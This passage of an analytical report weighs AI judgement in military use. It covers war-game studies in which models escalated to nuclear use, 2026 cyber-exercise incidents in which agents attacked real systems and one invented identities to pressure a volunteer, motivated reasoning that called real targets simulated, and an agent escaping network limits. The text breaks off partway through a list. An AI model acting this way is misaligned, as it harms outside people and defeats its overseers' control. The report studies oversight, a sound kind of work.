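The case for AI judgement is strongest in forecasting. Metaculus is a website where people and programs give probabilities for future events, such as whether a US state will restrict the building of data centres. In February, Metaculus (2026) rated its professional forecasters above AI, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On September 5, an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth. The article also cites a July analysis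 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that AI forecast as well as "superforecasters", the people with the best forecasting records.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares forecasting tournaments to exhibition matches and warns that success in them doesn't prove AI equal to people. The warning carries more weight because its author works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, and so has a reason to praise AI. The article attributes AI's advantage mainly to speed, since a model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The article also lists AI's faults, including overconfidence and mistakes in applying probability.

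A commander deciding whether to attack has to know what will happen if the unit fires and what will happen if it doesn't. Most questions in forecasting tournaments are only about whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions like the commander's about a year ago, and AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts interviewed for the article thought AI had improved since but was still behind the best humans.

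Even a correct forecast of what follows an action can mislead. Suppose there were 100 past crises, 50 tense and 50 calm. Commanders struck first in 40 of the tense ones and 10 of the calm ones. The enemy attacked in 80% of the tense crises and 20% of the calm ones, whether or not anyone had struck first. Overall, the enemy attacked after 34 of the 50 strikes (68%), but in only 16 of the 50 crises without a strike (32%). A system that learned from these records would correctly forecast more attacks after a strike. An adviser could wrongly conclude that striking provokes attacks, when in this example it has no effect and both are simply more common in tense crises. A system needs to distinguish causation from correlation before its forecasts can guide a decision to use force.

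### Choosing a response in simulated crises

Researchers can't test models in real wars, so they use war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, copies of one model ran eight invented nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The games opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game opened without conflict. The models rarely launched nuclear strikes.

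Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones also escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, across seven scenarios, including a contest for resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. Each turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Each model played a side 14 times, including both sides of one game against itself.

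| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached at least the threat of a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 (86%) | 9 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 (79%) | 4 (29%) | 1 (7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 (64%) | 5 (36%) | 2 (14%) |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen move with a more violent one, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. The moves it had chosen were still severe: a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war, in one game.

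No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although the list of moves included eight, from a minor one to complete surrender. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position.

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when it had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons when playing one of its six sides in games without a deadline and all eight of its sides in games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. But anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have judged it restrained.

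These games also give the clearest evidence that forecasting well and responding well are separate abilities. Payne scored moves from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and Claude's forecasts in open-ended games missed by 85 points on average. Claude was the most accurate forecaster of the three models but also used tactical nuclear weapons most often. Awareness of a bias didn't help much either. On one turn, Claude's written reasoning included the possibility that it was "under-weighing the risks" of escalation, but it then escalated to threatening a strategic strike.

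In a later test with a different design, models chose nuclear options less often. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

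These rates aren't directly comparable with Payne's, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when answering a question. A model with a 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use on each of 16 independent turns would use nuclear weapons in about 26% of games, still far below the 64% to 86% that Payne found. The two studies tested different models, but the rest of the gap probably comes from the game, in which each side wanted territory and had to respond to an opponent's escalation.

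Jensen and colleagues' most useful finding for a commander may be that all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. The researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets answers vary, so an army could reduce this inconsistency by asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer. But a majority vote can't correct a bias that most of the answers share. The benchmark also doesn't define right answers, so it can't show that any particular threat was disproportionate.

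These experiments are all games, so their results may not carry over to a real command post. Nobody dies, there are no lawyers or superior officers, and Payne's instructions gave one of the two leaders a risk-tolerant and unpredictable character. Rivera and colleagues warn against treating their results as a forecast of how real military systems would act. Humans escalate in games too, and Payne had no human players for comparison, so the table can't show that people would have done better.

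Other studies have made that comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite a war game about a conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Rivera and colleagues cite older research in which heavily computerised war games were more likely to end in nuclear use. Neither study tested the models of 2026, but given these findings, the burden of proof is on anyone who says that software will be calmer than people because it has no fear or anger. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so a model's bias is more likely to affect such a decision through the advice it gives.

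### Acting beyond what anyone permitted

An agent's authority is what its operators have allowed it to do. In 2026, several agents exceeded their authority during cybersecurity exercises in which an agent tries to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data.

The best-documented case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 attempts by seven models at such an exercise. AISI staff had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, and had switched off filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

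In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm and concluded that the agents had acted this way to complete their task. It accepted part of the blame, because faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told it not to deceive outsiders. But the agent also exceeded its limits in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly.

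Anthropic has described four incidents involving its own models, also with safeguards off. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real systems. In one case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the company shared a name with the fictional target. A third model, which Anthropic had not released, eventually concluded that its surroundings were real and stopped. Anthropic then reran that episode from various points, and the model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

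OpenAI found a similar problem in internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra and cancelled the model's launch, which it had planned for October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority or on telling users what it had done. In some tests it continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. The press accounts give no failure rates, so no one outside OpenAI can tell how far short the model fell. OpenAI at least had no commercial reason to exaggerate a fault that led it to cancel a launch.

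### Why training for results may hide the risk

Developers train agents partly by scoring their attempts at tasks and adjusting the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Suppose the permitted way of solving a task works 5% of the time, while breaking into someone else's computer works 40% of the time. If the agent scores 1 for finishing and 0 for anything else, the expected scores are 0.05 and 0.40, and stopping to ask permission scores 0. This scoring ignores the harm to the computer's owner. If developers deducted 10 points for that harm, and it happened half the time, the expected score for breaking in would be 0.40 − 5 = −4.6. But developers can only deduct points for harm that they anticipate and detect.

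The same process could distort how an agent assesses its situation. Training tasks usually take place in simulations, where an agent that concludes "this isn't real" is correct and can carry on. An agent could learn to conclude this whenever it helps to finish the task, even when it is acting on the real internet.

Direct evidence for this explanation is thin. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning occurred during training but didn't become more common over time, which counts against the idea that the scores rewarded it. The GPT-6.1 Astra case fits the explanation better. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to leave hard tasks unfinished but worse at staying within its limits. Jain described balancing the two as difficult. One model can't establish a general rule, but the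 trade-off makes sense, because an agent that has learned to get past obstacles may treat a prohibition as another obstacle.

### Why a system's own assurance is not independent evidence

The value of an agent's report that its action is safe depends on how often it would say the same about an unsafe action. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 800 are safe. If it calls 99% of the safe ones safe, but also 90% of the unsafe ones, it approves 792 safe actions and 180 unsafe ones. Its approval therefore raises the probability that an action is safe from 80% to only 81%. An outside reviewer who passes 99% of the safe actions and 10% of the unsafe ones would approve 792 safe actions and 20 unsafe ones, which raises the probability to about 98%.

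An agent that misjudges an action also tends to misjudge whether the action is safe. If a planner and a separate checker each miss 5% of dangers independently, both will miss the same danger 0.25% of the time. If the same faulty reasoning produces both the plan and the check, that rate could rise to 5%, the same as with no check.

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) repeated Anthropic's early explanation of the 2026 incidents, which was that its models had reasonably mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation and acknowledges that it relied too much on what the models had written about their own beliefs. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the task history, they were much more likely to identify the systems as real. The evidence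 was therefore clear enough for the model to interpret correctly, at least when it had no attack to finish.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this more directly for AISI. Long-running agents periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from it. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before the attack on the software project and added up to 16 facts showing that the volunteer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue in a simulation. The more facts they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 facts. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked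 in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the volunteer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models. The researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that the models gave about the volunteer, all of which supported the conclusion that the volunteer was simulated. If the errors had been random, some would have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task, though they describe their evidence for the cause as indirect.

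A separate checker doesn't solve the problem if it relies on the agent's own account. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning described the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour in its tests. This suggests that a weapon's checker should get the sensor data and orders directly, not just the planner's explanation of why a strike is permitted.

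### Do newer models stop or ask?

Defenders of AI judgement can reply that Mythos 5 was an unusually bad model, and that later ones flag doubts and stop. Anthropic's simulated replication of its own incident supports this. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 4.7, an older model, also attacked much less often once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

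Järviniemi and colleagues ran a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it didn't try.

| Model | Developer | Attempted the attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
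| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, and the later ones usually stopped for the right reason. OpenAI's models got worse with each release, from 0% to 7% to 32%. GPT-5.5 had a perfect score, but it mostly stopped when it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same approach might go ahead.

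Anthropic's models may have improved less than their results suggest. The newer models wrote that they might be in a test of their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, and a model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have been more careful on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it wrote, correctly, that the results from its tools were fabricated. Results also depend heavily on the test's set-up. Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully about 30% of the time in Anthropic's test but 0.3% of the time in AISI's. Neither figure measures how often it asked a person for permission first.

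Järviniemi and colleagues caution that their results come from cybersecurity exercises and may not apply elsewhere. An image classifier in a drone can't invent an excuse for attacking, because it does no planning. The danger is greater with an agent that is given a military objective, can choose its methods and has some discretion over when to consult its operator.

Until such agents reliably stop themselves, something outside them has to stop them. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to be offline, reached a public chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

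## How often do human supervisors catch a machine's mistakes?

Human supervisors often miss a machine's mistakes, and in some experiments they miss most of them. In the earlier invented example, System B was safer than System A only because it flagged all 20 of its errors and its reviewer rarely misjudged them. If the reviewer caught fewer than 15, System B would be the more dangerous system. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that programmers reviewing an AI agent's work caught and fixed 39% of its hidden errors. At that rate, about 12 of System B's errors would remain, compared with 5 for System A.

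### What a useful check requires

A reviewer needs independent information, enough time, the competence to judge, and the freedom to refuse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control in general as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and a review fails if any part of that loop breaks.

Reviewers lose independent information when they see only what the software selected. Suppose a program labels a van as a rocket launcher and shows an officer only the cropped picture it used. The officer sees the same blurred tube that caused the error. A second camera angle or a radio call to a nearby patrol might reveal that the tube is a drainpipe.

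Reviewers don't have enough time when targets arrive faster than people can check them, or when an incoming missile would land before the check is finished. They become less competent when they no longer do the work themselves. They can also lose the freedom to refuse while the written rules stay the same. If an officer has to write a report to justify each refusal but not each approval, or if a commander compares daily strike totals, the officer will probably refuse less often.

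Human review can miss most wrongful attacks even if each step usually succeeds. Suppose the evidence needed to expose a wrongful attack is on the reviewer's screen 70% of the time, the reviewer has time to look at it in 70% of those cases, understands it in 80% of the cases where they look, and refuses the attack in 90% of the cases where they understand. The review then stops 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 35%, of wrongful attacks.

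### Why attention and skill fade

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, such as approving a strike on a van that the software has wrongly labelled. In an error of omission, a person misses a danger because the software didn't flag it. Omissions are harder to notice, since nothing appears on the screen. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) warns that a model told to look for one thing may leave out hazards it would otherwise report, and that a person who trusts the model will find it hard to spot them.

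The classic account of the supervisor's problem is "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Remote operators on long shifts face the same difficulty. The person's skills also decline from lack of use, yet machines tend to fail in unusual situations, so the person must take over in the hardest cases. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) raises the same concern about pathologists, who need to keep examining tissue themselves to notice when diagnostic software is wrong.

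Rare errors are especially hard to catch. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched pictures for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. So as software becomes more reliable, reviewers can miss a larger share of its remaining errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

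A reviewer who relaxes as the software improves can cancel out the improvement. If a program is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewer catches 60% of the errors, 4% of cases end in an error. If engineers cut the program's error rate to 5% but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20% of the errors, the final error rate is still 4%.

### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simplified military task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong. They were told it came from an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. They changed it in 23% of those rounds.

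With AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those who knew most. This fits the theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these rates measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often they were wrong to, because changing an answer is the right choice when the advice is correct.

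Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and this time measured mistakes directly. After statistical adjustment, cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8% of the easier rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, compared with 18% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but the difference in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Military training may explain it, but because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point, other differences between the groups could too.

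The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of rounds, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than automation bias. That figure looks too high because it seems to count rounds in which cadets already agreed with the AI and had no answer to change. It is based on 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice. Distrust can still cause disasters. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

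*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, or 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.23). Their 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, finds the same pattern.

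The result depends on who is better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from a single experiment show the difference:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

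Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task know when to overrule the software, while people who are bad at it don't. If so, human review is least useful for tasks where the software already outperforms its reviewers, which are also the tasks armies are most tempted to automate.

These averages don't settle whether a weapon needs a human reviewer, because accuracy usually counts every mistake equally. A reviewer who wrongly blocks ten lawful strikes but stops one on a crowded hospital lowers the accuracy score, but most people would still want that reviewer. The averages also combine many kinds of task, and results varied widely among them.

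Programming experiments more closely resemble the supervision of autonomous systems, because an agent does the work and a person decides whether to accept it. Dissanayake and her co-authors had 36 programmers each complete six tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. They were usually confident even when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those tasks. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

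### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

AI companies have started to publish figures from real use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were dangerous, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

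Anthropic therefore ran a test with a known right answer. It paid 1,053 testers to use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the filter missed. Adding human review to the filter would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the filter's, so the commands that the filter missed were evidently also hard for people to catch.

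Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product, and the testers had none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than people working on real projects. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Even so, the drop over a session fits Bainbridge's argument. Experienced users seem to move from being in the loop to being on it. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks.

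### The Patriot losses of 2003

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) that was apparently heading for the battery, and the battery's human crew decided to fire.

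The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry found that the crew lacked almost everything they needed for a useful check. The battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about other air traffic. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised on generic threats instead of learning to recognise false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course.

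On April 2, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer responded to a false ballistic-missile track by ordering the launchers made ready. The launchers were in automatic mode, so they fired, although the officer had not meant the order as approval to shoot at that track.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures, along with an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Those settings suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews did not face one. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic-missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft during the campaign. With so many more friendly flights than missile attacks, even a very low rate of misclassification would endanger friendly pilots, for the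 same reason that the detector in the village example raised so many false alarms.

### The test-car death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board published a reconstruction in 2019:

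- **5.6 seconds before impact:** the car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions at each switch, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers had made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.
- **1.2 seconds before:** the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, to avoid needless hard stops and give the operator time to act, but the car didn't alert the operator during the pause.
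- **0.2 seconds before:** the alarm sounded and the car began to slow down. The operator took the wheel just before impact and braked after it.

The investigators concluded that the operator had been looking at her phone for much of the journey and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. They also blamed Uber for failing to guard against operators' complacency. A few months before the collision, the company had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

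The software's designers were relying on the operator as a backup, but she behaved as if it could drive by itself. She had the authority to intervene, and would have had enough time if she had been watching the road. But Uber had given her a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, with nobody beside her to notice when she stopped watching.

### Lavender and the time available for review

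Lavender is software that the Israeli military used during the war in Gaza to help identify members of armed groups. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* published an investigation based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, with a known error rate of about 10%. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

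If this account is right, the check could catch a woman wrongly marked as a militant, but it had almost no chance of catching the important errors. It would miss a male police officer, aid worker or relative whose phone use resembled a fighter's. An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though nobody has shown that the military attacked everyone on the list.

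The Israeli military denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. They cite a later *Washington Post* investigation and attribute how the system was used to the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept. Typical review times remain unclear, because a written duty to verify doesn't show how long officers actually spent and the testimony of six officers may not be representative. The military could settle the question by publishing its review times.

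Whatever happened in Gaza, a fixed number of reviewers has less time to check each target as software proposes more of them. Three reviewers have 10,800 seconds of working time per hour (3 × 3,600). If software proposes 100 targets an hour, they have 108 seconds for each one, and at 1,000 targets they have 10.8 seconds. The last column of the table shows how many reviewers are needed if a proper check takes ten minutes.

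| Targets proposed per hour | Time per target with three reviewers | Reviewers needed for ten-minute checks |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 600 seconds | 3 |
| 71 | 152 seconds | 12 |
| 100 | 108 seconds | 17 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 seconds | 167 |

The second row is based on a real system. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or 71 an hour around the clock. People still validate the targets, but the article asks when that validation becomes a fiction. The table also makes the reviewers' task look easier than it is, because it allows no time for breaks, discussion or a second look.

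Targeting software appeals to armies partly because it saves staff. Kahn and her co-authors report that one American corps used the targeting system Maven to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell, with twenty people doing work that had taken more than two thousand. If the army added hundreds of reviewers to check the output, it would lose much of that saving.

### Does approval give bad systems a good name?

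Critics argue that weak review can do more harm than no review, because it makes people comfortable with a system they would otherwise reject. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made this case in 2022 after examining 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He found little evidence that people could provide the oversight these policies required, and concluded that the policies helped agencies justify using flawed software. Green would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt the software.

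The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related problem, which she named the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, even if that person had little real control. The Tempe case partly fits. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. But she did neglect a task that she could have performed, so she was not merely a scapegoat. (Cases in which nobody can fairly be blamed raise the separate problem of the responsibility gap.)

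In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar argues that a human who approves AI-generated targets may contribute only "nominal input", because the software has already turned raw information into a target profile and stripped away its context. To decide whether a civilian has joined the fighting, for example, an officer must know what the person is doing at that moment, which a list of matching data points may not show. In her view, the officer's approval then gives the system an illusory legitimacy.

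Villar's argument is convincing when the reviewer sees only a name and a score. It is less convincing as an objection to all software that proposes targets, because an army could require the officer to examine live video and the original intelligence before approving a target. Villar accepts tools that present information and leave the officer to work out who is a lawful target. Her argument supports a rule about what reviewers must see more than a ban on machine suggestions.

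Human review can also be meaningful when the AI is opaque. Critics doubt this because a neural network's calculations don't translate into reasons a person can follow. But a reviewer mainly needs to know whether the building is a barracks, and can find that out from other evidence. Commanders have long acted on reports from informants whose minds they couldn't inspect. Opacity is a serious problem when the only evidence is the network's own score, as when software picks a man because his pattern of phone calls resembles a fighter's.

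### Which remedies work?

Training probably helps. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit, and in the programming experiment, self-described beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects while advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Feedback may also help. The programmers saw their results after the first three tasks, and their success rate with hidden defects rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could account for some of this.

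People seem to stay alert only briefly after an obvious failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. These samples are small, but they suggest that an army can't rely on one bad incident to keep its reviewers alert for the rest of a campaign.

**Forced delay** gives reviewers time but reduces output. If each of three reviewers must spend at least three minutes on a target, they can approve no more than 60 an hour, however many the software proposes. The delay is useful only if reviewers have something to examine. A better version makes them record their own judgement before they see the software's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Neither version suits a battery that has only seconds to stop a missile.

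**Independent evidence** addresses the cause of the problem most directly. If the software chose a building from satellite pictures, the reviewer could check it against a drone's live video or a report from someone on the ground. Designers often offer explanations and confidence scores instead, but Vaccaro and her co-authors found that neither made a significant difference on average. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the task. So a useful explanation would point to something the reviewer can verify, such as the video frame in which a launcher appears. Checking must also take little effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so required extra work.

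**Second reviewers**, like the separate checkers of AI agents, help only if they make different mistakes from the first reviewer. A second review may add little if the second person can see that the first has approved, or looks at the same misleading picture. Anthropic's data show this kind of overlap between people and software. Reviewing everything twice also halves the time for each review, which would be 54 seconds for the three reviewers with 100 targets an hour.

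Human supervisors may be more effective if they are asked for approval less often. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's overall plans but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. Some of those rejections surely reflected taste rather than danger, but people seem to examine a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones. The Cipher Brief recommends limiting how many priority alerts each person receives in a given period.

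**Seeded errors** are mistakes deliberately added to the queue to test whether reviewers catch them. Airport security managers, for example, project images of fake weapons onto X-ray pictures of real luggage. Seeding also makes errors more common, which should help reviewers stay attentive. If 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, adding 40 false ones raises the share of errors from 1% to almost 5%. The system must make it impossible to fire at a seeded target, and the seeded errors must resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the fakes.

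Commanders can also use seeded errors to measure their reviewers. The Cipher Brief proposes treating approval rates near 100% as a warning sign, but a rate that high could mean either that the reviewer is careless or that the machine is accurate. Commanders can tell the difference by measuring the share of seeded errors the reviewer catches, if the sample is large enough. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 has a measured catch rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

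## How does teleoperation of military robots work, and where does it fail?

A teleoperator steers the robot and fires any weapon it carries over a data link, which gives them more control than a reviewer who only approves targets proposed by a program. But the operator knows only what the camera captures and the link transmits, and the picture can be late, narrow, blurred or missing.

### One control cycle

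An operator driving a robot repeats this cycle continuously:

1. A camera on the robot takes a picture. At 30 frames a second, up to 33 milliseconds (ms) pass before the next one.
2. A computer on the robot compresses the video, because the link can't carry all of it.
3. A radio, satellite terminal or fibre-optic cable sends the video to the operator's station.
4. The station decodes the video and shows it on a screen.
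5. The operator notices something, decides what to do and moves a joystick or presses a button.
6. The link carries the command back to the robot.
7. The robot's actuators, such as its motors, brakes and gun mount, carry out the command.

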